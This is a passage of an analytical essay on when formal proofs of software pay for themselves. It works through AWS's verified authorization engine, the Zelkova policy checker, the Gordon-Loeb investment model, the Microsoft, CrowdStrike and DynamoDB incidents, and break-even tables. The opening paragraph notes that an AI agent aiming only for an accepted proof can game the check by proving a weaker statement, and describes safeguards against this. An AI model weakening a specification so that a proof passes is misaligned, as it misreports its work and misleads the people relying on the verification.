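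None of these savings removes the need to check the specification, and AI makes that check more important. An agent whose only goal is an accepted proof can get one by proving something weaker. For this reason, Silva and colleagues need a separate checker, and Hickey forbids his agents to weaken a statement in order to prove it. Hickey also has the agents restate each specification in simpler terms, with a machine-checked proof that the original implies the restatement, so that he can read the short version and decide whether it says what was wanted. At Bullish, people still vouch that a theorem proved in one system means the same as the assumption it replaces in another.

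The cost of that check depends on what the specification can be compared with. AWS had an old engine that could answer any request, so much of the comparison ran automatically. Cryptographers can compare their specifications with published standards. A company specifying a new product has neither, so it must pay people who know what the product should do to read the specification and argue about it.

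## Counting the uses that share the cost

The cost per use of a proof is its total cost divided by the number of uses, so it depends on what a company counts as a use. Suppose the authorization engine had the larger of the two budgets guessed at earlier, $20 million, and that upkeep costs $2 million a year for the ten years the engine runs. AWS then spends $40 million in total.

| What counts as a use | Number over ten years | Cost of each |
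|---|---|---|
| A request | 3.8 × 10^17 | 11 cents per billion |
| A running copy of the engine | 1 million (assumed) | $40 |
| A customer | 2 million (AWS publishes only "millions") | $20 |
| An AWS service that calls the engine | 200 | $200,000 |
| A change to the engine | 120 (assumed, one a month) | $333,000 |
| A year in service | 10 | $4 million |

AWS spends the same $40 million in every row. If the proof saved no one anything, that money would be wasted even at 11 cents per billion requests. Dividing the cost by a large number strengthens the case for a proof only if some benefit grows with that number.

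Different benefits of verification grow with different counts. More requests mean more computing time to save and more chances to hit a rare fault. More changes mean more occasions when a proof can replace slow, cautious testing. The number of copies matters when somebody has to replace them one at a time. AWS can update its own servers, but a company that has sold a million electronic door locks may have to visit a million doors. The number of customers matters because of the income they bring.

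Years in service have a more limited effect. If *U* is the up-front cost, *k* the yearly upkeep, *n* the number of uses a year and *T* the years in service, then

> cost per use = (*U* + *kT*) / (*nT*) = *U* / (*nT*) + *k* / *n*.

Only the first term shrinks as the engine is used for more years. With the figures above, the engine costs $6 million a year over five years, $4 million over ten and $3 million over twenty, and it never costs less than the $2 million of upkeep.

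A provider may also replace the code long before it retires the service. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) reports that programs customers wrote for the storage service S3 in 2006 still work unchanged, even though AWS has since rewritten all the code that handles a request. A specification of what customers see could have lasted those twenty years, with additions for new features, while a proof about the 2006 code would have stopped applying when AWS replaced that code.

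A company should therefore amortize the specification and the code proof separately, each over its own lifetime. Suppose the specification costs $1 million and lasts twenty years, and the code proof costs $4 million and lasts five. The yearly cost is $50,000 plus $800,000, or $850,000. Spreading the whole $5 million over twenty years gives $250,000, less than a third of the true figure.

### Computing time

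Dafny removes proof steps when it compiles code, so they add nothing to a program's running time. Chakarov and colleagues found that average latency, the time a caller waits for an answer, was 65% lower across all services with AWS's verified engine than with the old one. On four busy services, average latency fell by 69%, and the time within which 99% of calls finish fell by 83%.

Those numbers agree with the team's claim of a threefold speed-up, since a call that takes 35% of its former time runs about 2.9 times as fast, and one that takes 31% runs 3.2 times as fast. In AWS's 2024 post, Cook wrote that the new engine is "50% faster". That could mean half the time per call, which is twice the speed, or it could mean one and a half times the speed. Both are smaller than the speed-up in the paper, and neither Cook nor the engine's team explains the gap. The paper's figures are better to use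 because the team describes how it measured them, with week-long samples before and after the switch.

A careful rewrite without proofs would have captured some of the 65% gain, but nobody has measured how much. The team rewrote an engine that was about ten years old, and the rewrite alone was already faster in early tests. The proof made further optimization safe. During the trial on live traffic, the engineers removed redundant computation and avoided copying unchanged data, re-proved the code each time, and never saw an optimization cause a wrong answer.

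Whatever the cause, the value of a speed-up is easy to calculate:

> yearly saving = seconds saved per call × calls per second × 8,760 hours × price of a core-hour.

Suppose an optimization saves one microsecond per call. At 1.2 billion calls a second, it saves 1,200 seconds of computing every second, which frees 1,200 processor cores, each of which runs one stream of instructions. Over a year that is 10.5 million core-hours, worth about $420,000 at an assumed 4 cents each. For a company with 1,000 calls a second, the same optimization frees a thousandth of a core, worth about 35 cents a year.

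Chakarov and colleagues withhold absolute times, so the table estimates how many microseconds AWS's new engine saves by applying the 65% reduction to three guesses at the old engine's running time.

| Assumed time per call, old engine | Saved per call | Yearly value at 1.2 billion calls a second | Yearly value at 1,000 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 3.25 | $1.4 million | $1.14 |
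| 15 microseconds | 9.75 | $4.1 million | $3.42 |
| 50 microseconds | 32.5 | $13.7 million | $11.39 |

On the middle guess, the saving alone roughly matches the proof's assumed cost of $4 million a year. That estimate of the saving is somewhat high. Part of the latency may be waiting rather than computing, and the freed cores are spread in small fractions across more than 200 services, so AWS gains money only where it can use them for something else. But the order of magnitude is probably right, and the smaller company could not save this much at any plausible speed-up.

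These gains can justify the expense in hindsight, but they probably don't explain why AWS agreed to it. In 2024, Cook called the efficiency an unexpected discovery. *A decade of mathematical certainty*, Amazon Science's retrospective on Cook's group, calls it "perhaps the most surprising finding" of ten years' work. The engine's team had aimed to match or beat the old speed, mainly so that the switch would not hurt customers.

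### Rare faults

If a fault strikes one request in a trillion, the average time between failures is a trillion divided by the rate of requests.

| System | Requests | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization engine | 1.2 billion a second | 14 minutes |
| S3 | 200 million a second | 83 minutes |
| Hypothetical company | 1,000 a second | 32 years |
| Small service | 10 million a day | 274 years |

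The traffic figure in the last row comes from O'Reilly's *Wrapping Up*, an extract from a book on keeping software running, which counts almost 11 billion requests to such a service in three years. The chance that a one-in-a-trillion fault occurs at least once in that time is about 1%. At AWS the same fault would occur about 100 times a day. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that people are bad at estimating how often supposedly rare combinations of events occur in such systems. This is one reason design reviews miss them.

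AWS does not necessarily need proofs more than a small company does, because high traffic also helps side-by-side testing find rare disagreements faster, as it did when AWS replaced the engine.

If *N* independent trials produce no failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. AWS's final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, so the rate of disagreement is probably below 3 in 10^15. The engine handles 3.8 × 10^16 requests a year, so there could still be up to about 110 disagreements a year. Those 10^15 requests are just under ten days of full traffic. A company with 1,000 requests a second that ran the same comparison for the same length of time would have far fewer trials and a much weaker bound per request. But it would also handle far fewer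 requests a year, so its bound would be the same 110 disagreements a year.

For accidental failures, a given period of side-by-side running gives both companies about the same assurance per year. High traffic is therefore a weaker argument for proof than the table of failure times suggests, at least when there is an old version to compare against. The 110 is an optimistic bound, because customers often repeat the same requests, so the trials are not fully independent.

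A proof has the advantage for inputs that haven't arrived yet, because it already covers the new policies that next year's customers will write. It also covers inputs that somebody constructs on purpose. An attacker who finds a request that the engine wrongly allows can send it immediately, however unlikely it was to arise by chance. This is equally true at 1,000 requests a second, so traffic doesn't measure exposure to attack.

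### A component outside the request path

Counting requests can also lead a company to verify the wrong component. In October 2025, customers in AWS's main region on the US east coast lost access to the database DynamoDB. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the failure in a talk, and Kazuya published a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Programs reach DynamoDB through a name, which DNS, the internet's directory system, translates into a numerical address. In the background, AWS software decides how to divide traffic among hundreds of machines and writes the plan into DNS. Three copies of the part that applies plans run in separate data-centre zones, so that one can fail without disrupting the service.

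The outage came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. Unusual delays led one copy to install an outdated plan, and a cleanup step immediately deleted the records that the plan relied on, which left the name with no addresses.

The software that applies plans never handles a customer's request, so counting only the requests it handles would make the cost of any proof look enormous. For a component like this, the better count is the traffic that depends on it. Customers in the region could not connect until that software had done its job, and hundreds of DynamoDB tables each receive half a million requests a second or more.

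The same outage shows the danger of spreading a proof's cost over many years. According to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), AWS had not modelled this part of DynamoDB beforehand. When its engineers wrote a TLA+ model after the incident, they found that the original design did not contain the race condition and that later incremental changes had introduced it. A proof finished at launch would have been correct but would not have prevented the outage. To claim ten years of use for a proof, a company has to re-check it against ten years of changes, and that work is the upkeep in the formula above.

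### Changes

Changes also bring a benefit. S3 keeps an index of where each stored object is. Before AWS had a formal specification, its engineers changed the index only three or four times a year, after long testing, because mistakes in it would be so serious. With the specification, they released improvements every one to two months, according to Cook's 2024 account. That is six to twelve releases a year, or one and a half to four times as many.

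The gain depends on how many improvements are waiting for a release. If a team finishes improvements at random times and releases at regular intervals, each improvement waits half an interval on average. The specification shortens the interval from three and a half months to a month and a half, which cuts the average wait from 1.75 months to 0.75 and brings each improvement forward by about a month. If an improvement is worth $100,000 a month, a team that finishes twelve a year gains $1.2 million and a team that finishes two gains $200,000. The number of requests affects the gain only indirectly, because an improvement is usually worth more when more people use it.

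AWS describes a similar effect in cryptography, where optimized code often needed months of review before release. But repairing the proofs that a change breaks uses up part of the time saved. As with seL4, repairs are quick for small optimizations and slow for deep changes, so the net time saved depends on which kind of change a component mostly receives.

The S3 figures come from the head of the programme and compare the index before and after verification, with no similar unverified system as a control. They also don't show that a company needs a proof of its code. The work AWS has described on the index began with a model of the design, which costs far less than a proof of the code. AWS reported in 2026 that automated proofs check the index's consistency whenever engineers submit new code, but it gave no release rate for the period since it introduced them. A company that mainly wants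 to release faster should probably try a model first.

### One theorem or one solver

More than 200 services use the authorization engine, and they differ in their policies, data and hardware. These differences affected how much faster each service became, but a single theorem about the shared code covers them all.

But a correct engine enforces a policy exactly as written, even when the customer has written the wrong one. In an example from AWS, a customer wants to keep one user out of an S3 bucket (a container for files) and writes a statement that allows everybody except that user. The engine then opens the bucket to almost everyone in the world. No theorem about the engine could catch this error, because the error is in the policy.

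AWS catches such errors with a separate policy checker, which it calls Zelkova. It turns each customer's policy into its own formula, and here the formula is true of a request when

> (Resource = test-bucket) and (Principal ≠ the excluded user).

A principal is whoever makes the request. AWS also keeps a reference policy that gives anonymous strangers access. The checker uses a solver to look for a request that the reference policy allows and the customer's policy denies. It finds none here, because an anonymous stranger is never the excluded user. The customer's policy is therefore at least as permissive as the reference, and the checker warns that the bucket is public. If the customer's policy also required requests to come from the office's network address, the solver would find a request from a stranger at another address, which the reference allows and the customer's policy denies. The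 checker would then report that the bucket is not public.

Each answer is a small theorem that covers every request the policy could ever receive and holds until the customer edits the policy. AWS spreads the cost of building the checker over all these different theorems, so the relevant count is the number of policies and edits. The benefit grows as customers' configurations become more varied, while a single theorem about shared code stops helping.

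A further request adds nothing to the cost of the engine's proof, but the checker needs some computing time for each new policy. If a solver needs a tenth of a second on one core per question, a million questions cost about $1.10 at 4 cents a core-hour, and a billion a day cost roughly $400,000 a year. This is small compared with the salaries of the people who build and maintain such a tool. A company with a thousand customers would still need those people, even though it would spend almost nothing on computing.

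It would not have to write a solver, however. cvc5, one of the solvers AWS uses, is an open-source program from a collaboration with Stanford, and its Stanford lead researcher had worked on its predecessors for almost 20 years before AWS became involved. Users everywhere share the cost of that work. Each company still has to translate its own configuration language into formulas and find a question worth checking for every customer. "Can strangers read this?" is useful to all of S3's customers. Other questions are useful to only one customer, but a large customer can spread the cost of its question over many policies. Bridgewater, an investment firm, wrote its security rules once in a form the checker can read and applies them to all its relevant policies.

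AWS's published volumes for this work count different things. In the abstract of a talk, *Zelkova*, AWS engineers reported that the policy checker had grown to over a billion solver queries a day. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* also gives a figure of about a billion solver calls a day, but for cvc5 alone and across several products, including checks on the output of AI models. The policy checker sends the same question to several solvers, so the number of solver calls can exceed the number of questions. A billion calls a day is about 11,600 a second, whereas the authorization engine handles more than a billion requests a second, so the two figures should not be added together.

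When every customer has a separate question, upkeep also includes testing changes to the solver. Stanford researcher Clark Barrett says that a change to the solver improves its performance 80% of the time and worsens it 20% of the time. A check that used to finish may then time out even though the customer hasn't changed the policy, so AWS has to test each new version on a large scale before relying on it. With the engine's single theorem, a solver upgrade can break a proof only on the engineers' side, before any customer sees the result.

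### When a count is too large

A company can easily persuade itself that it has AWS's scale. One warning sign is that it maintains many versions of its program. Suppose a software vendor has 500 customers on 40 versions, and each further version can reuse 80% of the first proof. If the first proof costs *U*, then all forty cost

> *U* × (1 + 39 × 0.2) = 8.8 *U*.

The vendor has about 57 customers for each full proof it pays for, rather than 500. If only half of the proof carries over, the total is 20.5 *U* and the number of customers per proof falls to 24. Versions also add to upkeep, because a fix to the shared part means re-checking it in every version.

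Frequent rewrites also reduce the number of uses that share the cost of a proof. If the company will replace a program in eighteen months, a proof of it covers only eighteen months of traffic, however long the product stays on sale. AWS faced the same problem with ShardStore, the software that S3 uses to store data on disks. According to Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*, full verification can take up to ten times the effort of building a system, and AWS judged it impractical for one as large as S3. The team instead used lighter automated checks, which found 16 bugs.

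Customer-specific code reduces the count most. If a vendor writes separate code for each customer, a proof of one customer's code doesn't cover another's. If customers write scripts that the vendor's program runs, a proof of the program covers how it runs the scripts but not what they do. The vendor can sometimes spread the cost across customers again by moving their differences out of the code and into settings written in a small, restricted language. One theorem then covers the program that reads the settings, and one solver can check each customer's settings. AWS's policy language allows this because it has no loops or stored state. Most scripting languages have these features, and a vendor whose customers depend on them would have to remove them first.

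## Estimating the revenue at risk and who bears the loss

The economic argument depends on the assumption that a security failure in the verified code would threaten AWS's main income. To test this, a company has to estimate its expected loss, which is the yearly probability of a failure multiplied by the money it would cost. Part of that cost is revenue at risk, the income the company would lose if customers left or refused to buy because of the failure. Another part is external loss, the harm to people other than the company that could have prevented the failure. A company that counts only its own losses will ignore external loss unless contracts or courts make it pay.

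### From a named failure to an expected loss

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Name one failure. "A breach" is too broad, because a proof covers one component under one specification. For an authorization engine, the failure might be that it allows requests that customers' policies deny, and an attacker uses this to read many customers' files.
2. Estimate its yearly probability, with the proof and without it.
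3. List the losses in money.
4. Mark which losses fall on the company that decides and which fall on others.

The probability is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a component has run for ten years without the failure. By the rule of three, which also bounds the disagreements between two engines after a long run without any, the true rate is probably below three failures in ten years. It could be one failure in four years or one in ten thousand. Attackers also choose when to strike, so past years are a poor sample of future ones. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), the starting point for most later work on this question, concedes that there is no simple procedure for finding these probabilities. A company should therefore try several probabilities and see whether its decision changes.

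Industry totals don't help much in estimating revenue at risk. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) cites an analysis of 606 software failures at 314 companies that put the losses at $1.7 trillion. That is about $2.8 billion per failure, probably because the sample consists of conspicuous disasters. The total also doesn't show how often such failures happen or who paid for them.

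A table of losses for one named failure is more useful. The provider is hypothetical, with sales of $10 billion a year, and every amount is assumed.

| Loss from one failure | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | $30 million | provider |
| Refunds under service contracts | $20 million | provider |
| Settlements and fines | $40 million | provider |
| Profit on customers who leave | $210 million | provider |
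| Customers' fraud, downtime and clean-up, beyond what the provider pays them | $800 million | customers |
| Harm to the customers' own users | $400 million | the public |

The fourth row assumes that 2% of sales disappear for three years. The revenue at risk is then $600 million, but the provider saves the cost of serving those customers. If it keeps 35 cents of each dollar as profit, it loses $210 million. The fifth row excludes payments the provider has already made to its customers, to avoid counting them twice.

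The provider's own loss is $300 million and the external loss is $1.2 billion. At a yearly probability of 1%, the expected losses are $3 million and $12 million a year. A proof that cut the probability to 0.2% would save the provider $2.4 million a year and everyone else $9.6 million. If the proof cost $4 million a year, the provider would reject it based on its own savings alone. Yet the proof would prevent about $10 million a year in losses, even excluding the revenue from departing customers, which would mostly go to rivals.

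*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) also separates a breach's private losses from its external losses. External losses can be impossible to recover through prices. In 2021 a fault in routing software at the French telecoms company Orange cut off emergency numbers for seven hours, and Bernardi and colleagues count five deaths as an indirect result. Refunding seven hours of telephone service would compensate for very little of that harm.

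### How much to spend, according to Gordon and Loeb

Once a company has an expected loss, it has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Gordon and Loeb describe the decision with a few quantities. Let *t* be the probability that someone attacks, *v* the probability that an attack succeeds, and λ the money lost if it does. They write *L* for *t* × λ, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability of a successful attack from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending:

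> net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] *L* − *z*.

If each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, the company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

To get numbers, they need a formula for *S*. One of the two families they study is

> *S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β,

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. They use α = 0.00001, β = 1 and *L* = $400,000 in an example. If *v* is 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000, and the spending works out as follows.

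| Spending | Expected loss that remains | Net benefit | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $2.00 |
| $20,000 | $166,667 | $13,333 | $1.39 |
| $41,421 | $141,421 | $17,157 | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0.50 |

The best amount to spend is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss. The company accepts the remaining expected loss of $141,421 because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

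Gordon and Loeb proved that for every member of both families, the best spending is below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the second family, where *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), very vulnerable information is expensive to protect. With the same α and *L*, the company should spend nothing when *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people may know about the planned sale that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

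People often quote the 37% as a general rule, but it depends on the shape of *S*. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and makes it worth spending close to 50%. He started from

> *S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for spending up to *b*, and 0 beyond it,

so that *b* buys complete security. The highest share worth spending is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1), which is 44% when *k* is 3 and 50% when *k* is 2. If *k* is below 2, the formula breaks one of the original smoothness conditions, which Willemson considers unnecessary. The share is then 79% at *k* = 1.1 and approaches 100% as *k* approaches 1. Near that point the line is almost straight, so each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the last, and it pays to go on until hardly any risk remains.

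A proof departs further from the 37% rule because most of its benefit comes at the end. According to Galois, a typical project sets up definitions, proves supporting lemmas and then proves the main theorem, and the client gets little before the last step. If the whole proof costs *C* and leaves a probability *w* of a successful attack, a rough formula is

> *S* = *v* for spending below *C*, and *S* = *w* from *C* upwards.

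The only sensible choices are to spend nothing or *C*, and the proof is worth buying if (*v* − *w*) *L* is greater than *C*. With the earlier figures and *w* = 0.05, it is worth up to $180,000, or 90% of the expected loss. A manager who capped spending at 37% of the expected loss would reject any proof that cost more than about $74,000. Cancelling a $180,000 proof halfway would waste nearly all of the $90,000 already spent, although writing the specification usually uncovers some bugs.

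Gordon and Loeb anticipated some of this. They exclude fixed costs, assume that the company already has some security in place, and acknowledge that real spending can be lumpy. They also leave out correlated risks and catastrophic losses, both of which AWS's defenders rely on. Their model doesn't cover a single investment that protects many sets of information with correlated risks, such as one in an authorization engine shared by all customers. They exclude catastrophic losses because a company that could be ruined won't treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to its expected loss. If a failure threatened AWS's main income, AWS would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

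The formula does show how external losses lead companies to spend too little. In the example above, suppose a breach also cost outsiders twice as much as it cost the company. Counting everyone's losses raises *L* to $1.2 million and the best spending to $144,949, three and a half times what the company would choose. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to gauge how large such external effects are and how far the law makes companies bear them.

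### What happened to income after real failures

In May and June 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the victims included 22 organizations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

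They had obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft uses to issue tokens that prove a user's identity. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, then postponed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email accept its tokens too, which gave the intruders access to essentially any mailbox on that service worldwide.

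The rule that business email accepts no token signed with a consumer key has the same form as the deny rule that AWS proved, so a proof could in principle have covered it. Such a proof would have kept the hackers out of the government mailboxes but left consumer accounts exposed. It would not have prevented the theft of the key, and when the Board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when that had happened. The Board judged the intrusion preventable. It found that Microsoft's culture had given too little priority to security and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked.

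Microsoft's customers bore most of the harm, and diplomats' emails are hard to price. In the quarter to June 2024, the first after the Board's report, Microsoft's revenue still rose 15% to $64.7 billion and its cloud revenue rose 21% to $36.8 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Q4 strong, Azure growth 29% and a bit light* (2024). Growth at Azure, Microsoft's rival to AWS, slowed from 31% to 29%, and the share price fell. But Silicon UK's *Microsoft Slowdown In Cloud Growth Worries Wall Street* (2024) reports that Microsoft partly blamed the slowdown on demand for AI that exceeded its capacity.

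CrowdStrike sells software that watches customers' computers for attacks. In July 2024, it accidentally crashed Windows machines around the world with a faulty update. Airlines cancelled flights, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike is a better test of revenue at risk than Microsoft because it sells little besides security software and its customers can buy from competitors.

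CrowdStrike (2025) reported quarterly revenue up 21% a year after the outage, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported growth of 26% a year later. The table adds two quarters in between, from Quartr's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and the company's year-end release (CrowdStrike, 2026). Recurring revenue is the yearly value of CrowdStrike's subscriptions.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth over a year | Recurring revenue | Growth over a year |
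|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (outage) | $964 million | 32% | about $3.9 billion | 32% |
| April 2025 | $1.10 billion | 20% | $4.44 billion | 22% |
| July 2025 | $1.17 billion | 21% | $4.66 billion | 20% |
| January 2026 | $1.31 billion | 23% | $5.25 billion | 24% |
| July 2026 | $1.47 billion | 26% | $5.84 billion | 25% |

Revenue never fell, but growth slowed sharply and then partly recovered. If recurring revenue had grown 25% in the year after the outage, as it did in the year to July 2026, it would have reached $4.85 billion, about $190 million more than it actually reached. If it had kept growing at 32%, the gap would have been about $470 million. The larger figure is probably too high, because growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. Some of the gap may also have had other causes than the outage.

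Few customers left. In June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) reported gross retention of 97%, meaning it had kept 97% of the previous year's recurring revenue before counting new sales. Retention can stay high for a while even when customers are unhappy, since many have multi-year contracts and replacing security software on thousands of machines is a lot of work. Each percentage point of the company's $4.44 billion in annual recurring revenue is worth $44 million a year. The company also had direct costs from the outage. Quartr reports that these were included in a net loss of $110.2 million for the quarter to April 2025, but not how much of the loss they explain.

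In October 2025, the race condition in DynamoDB's address records cut AWS customers off. AWS's sales that quarter were 24% higher than a year earlier, up from 20% growth the quarter before. Large customers can't move to another provider within a few weeks, so these figures are a poor measure of lasting damage. Refunds would also have been small compared with customers' losses. If a shop pays AWS $1,000 a month and loses $20,000 of sales during an outage, a full month's refund would still leave it with 95% of the loss.

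### What rising revenue can and cannot show

Revenue rose despite the failures, and none of these companies came close to losing its main income, which is evidence against the strongest reading of the premise. But rising revenue can't show that a failure cost nothing, because the company might have earned more without it. Demand for cloud computing was growing fast enough that it could have hidden considerable losses.

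One percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the quarter to June 2024 was $368 million, or about $1.5 billion over a year. If the intrusion had cost Microsoft that much business, growth would have been 21% instead of 22%, and nobody could have separated the difference from the effects of AI demand. But a 1% yearly chance of losing $1.5 billion in revenue is an expected loss of $15 million a year. A loss too small to see in the accounts can therefore justify the cost of a proof, provided the proof reduces the probability of that loss.

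Share prices don't fully solve this problem. Analysts can compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price they would have expected from the rest of the market. The gap is an estimate of what investors think the news will cost the company, so it leaves out external loss. It also includes the effect of any other news from the same days. Microsoft's shares fell in July 2024 over a two-point difference in Azure growth, and the intrusion would have needed a much larger effect to stand out. Comparing companies that suffered breaches with companies that didn't is also difficult. Large, successful companies attract more attackers and spend more on security, so differences in later growth may have little to do with the breach.

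The three cases are also too different from a large authorization failure to settle how many customers would leave after one. CrowdStrike and AWS had outages, while AWS proved its authorization engine mainly to prevent wrong decisions about access. Microsoft had a breach, but it affected 22 organizations out of more than a billion customers. An engine that exposed thousands of companies' files to one another could do much more damage to sales, because customers accept a shared cloud only if they trust it to keep their data separate.

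### Security as a reason to buy

Proofs can also raise income when nothing goes wrong. Cook says AWS funds the work because customers ask for it. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, he names finance, healthcare and government as fields where accuracy is not negotiable, though he is describing a product that checks the output of AI systems.

Unlike a prevented loss, a gain in sales doesn't have to be multiplied by a small probability. For the hypothetical provider with $10 billion in sales, winning 0.1% more business would bring in $10 million a year, or $3.5 million in profit. That is more than the $2.4 million a year it would save by making the failure less likely. So if Cook is right, the usual explanation puts too much emphasis on prevented losses and too little on added sales.

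But the evidence for such gains is thin. Cook gives no count of contracts that depended on a proof. A bank might praise AWS's proofs but have chosen AWS for its prices. To measure the gain, a company would have to ask its sales staff how many customers would have gone elsewhere without the proof, and lower their estimate because customers have little reason to admit they would have bought anyway.

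By contrast, a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems, where failures are especially serious, told a Galois employee that the company didn't win or lose sales on reliability or security. The leader thought the product was already better than its competitors' on both. A new way of making the software more correct would therefore add training and delays without bringing in money. But the company couldn't sell the product without compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand. This slowed releases and made the work hard to staff.

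This is a single conversation that Galois relays second-hand. But Galois sells proofs, so it has no incentive to exaggerate how little buyers care about them, and it says that most of its own sales calls end without a project. According to Galois, this is because many developers have "priced in" bugs and security flaws and see almost no value in having fewer.

Buyers who care about security may still not reward it, because they can't see it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models companies that protect their clients' data when clients can't observe how much each company spends on protection. Companies can try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard or by making companies bear losses that now fall on clients.

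A proof could serve as a signal of this kind, since anyone with the right tools can check it. But few buyers have those tools, and fewer still can tell whether the specification covers their concerns. They are more likely to look for a certificate, which rewards vendors only for meeting its requirements.

Japan's economy ministry is introducing such a scheme for suppliers, with ratings from three to five stars. A company can declare three stars itself, after a security expert confirms its answers, while four stars require an outside assessor. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, extended the Gordon-Loeb formula to this case. Spending has to cross a threshold before it earns a rating, and the rating then brings business as well as fewer attacks. If a fraction θ of the market requires ratings, a company's number of deals is

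> *N* (1 − θ) + θ *N*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of deals before the scheme and *N*ᵢ is the number that a company with rating *i* could win if every buyer required one. For an unrated company *N*ᵢ is zero.

Suppose *N* is 100 and each deal earns $10,000. If the whole market required ratings, a three-star company would keep all 100 deals and a four-star company would make 120. When 30% of the market requires ratings, an unrated company makes 70 deals, a three-star company 100 and a four-star company 106. The three-star rating is therefore worth $300,000, and the fourth star adds only $60,000. Kanai and Matsuura call the motive for getting the first rating survival and the motive for moving up growth. In their simulations, generous subsidies for the basic rating can leave companies stuck at that level, because moving up then looks expensive by comparison.

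A proof of code goes beyond the requirements of most certificates, including those of the highest Common Criteria level. A company that wants a proof to bring in sales therefore needs buyers who know what it is worth, or a certifier who will accept it in place of some of the tests.

Both accounts may be right about their own customers. Banks, hospitals and governments have auditors who ask how the cloud keeps their data separate, and these customers can cite a published proof in reply. If so, part of the demand Cook describes comes from compliance. The maker Galois describes already had an accepted way to satisfy its certifier, so a proof gave its customers nothing they needed.

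Government customers sometimes pay for security directly. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence, which included a log of who had opened which emails. Its security team had written an alert that used the log. Cheaper licences did not include the log, so Microsoft was charging extra for a way to detect a failure in its own service. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

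## Calculating the break-even point against cheaper methods

A proof pays for itself if it returns more over the code's years in service than the company spent on it. As before, *U* is the up-front cost, *k* the yearly upkeep and *T* the years in service. Let *d* be the amount by which the proof reduces the yearly probability of failure, *B* the loss the company itself would bear, and *s* any other yearly saving, such as computing time. The proof pays if

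> *T* × (*d* × *B* + *s* − *k*) > *U*.

Dividing by *T* and moving the upkeep across puts the yearly return on the left and the yearly cost on the right:

> *d* × *B* + *s* > *U* / *T* + *k*.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts much the same rule in words when he writes that, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. He thinks this may be partly because users bear the cost of bugs, but adds that proofs have been too expensive even for a developer who bore the full cost.

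The reduction *d* is a difference between two probabilities, so it depends heavily on the starting point. A company should measure it from code that its engineers have already reviewed, tested and fuzzed, and have written in a memory-safe language where possible. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes or wrong answers. If the engineers haven't done these things yet, the company should compare the proof with these much cheaper methods.

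### The same proof at two companies

The figures in this example are illustrative. A proof costs $10 million up front and $1 million a year to maintain, and the code stays in service for ten years. The proof must therefore return $2 million a year to break even.

If a proof costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of a failure from 1% to 0.5%, it pays for itself at a cloud provider that would lose $1 billion from the failure, because the reduction is worth $5 million a year. At a smaller firm that would lose $20 million, the same reduction is worth only $100,000 a year, a twentieth of the proof's cost.

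If AI cut both the up-front cost and the upkeep tenfold, the proof would have to return $200,000 a year, and the smaller firm would still get back only half of that. The break-even loss would fall from $400 million to $40 million, so the proof would become worthwhile for companies whose losses lie between those two figures. If AI cut the up-front cost tenfold but only halved the upkeep, the break-even loss would be $120 million.

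The next table changes one input at a time, at the original prices, and gives the value at which each company would break even.

| Input | Starting value | Provider breaks even at | Firm breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost | $10 million | $40 million | never |
| Yearly upkeep | $1 million | $4 million | never |
| Years in service | 10 | 2.5 | never |
| Other yearly savings | $0 | already pays | $1.9 million |
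| Reduction in yearly probability | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Loss borne | $1 billion or $20 million | $400 million | $400 million |

Each year, upkeep alone costs the firm ten times what it gains from the proof, so the proof would lose money even if it were free to produce or lasted forever. It could break even only if it prevented a much larger loss or brought large savings of some other kind.

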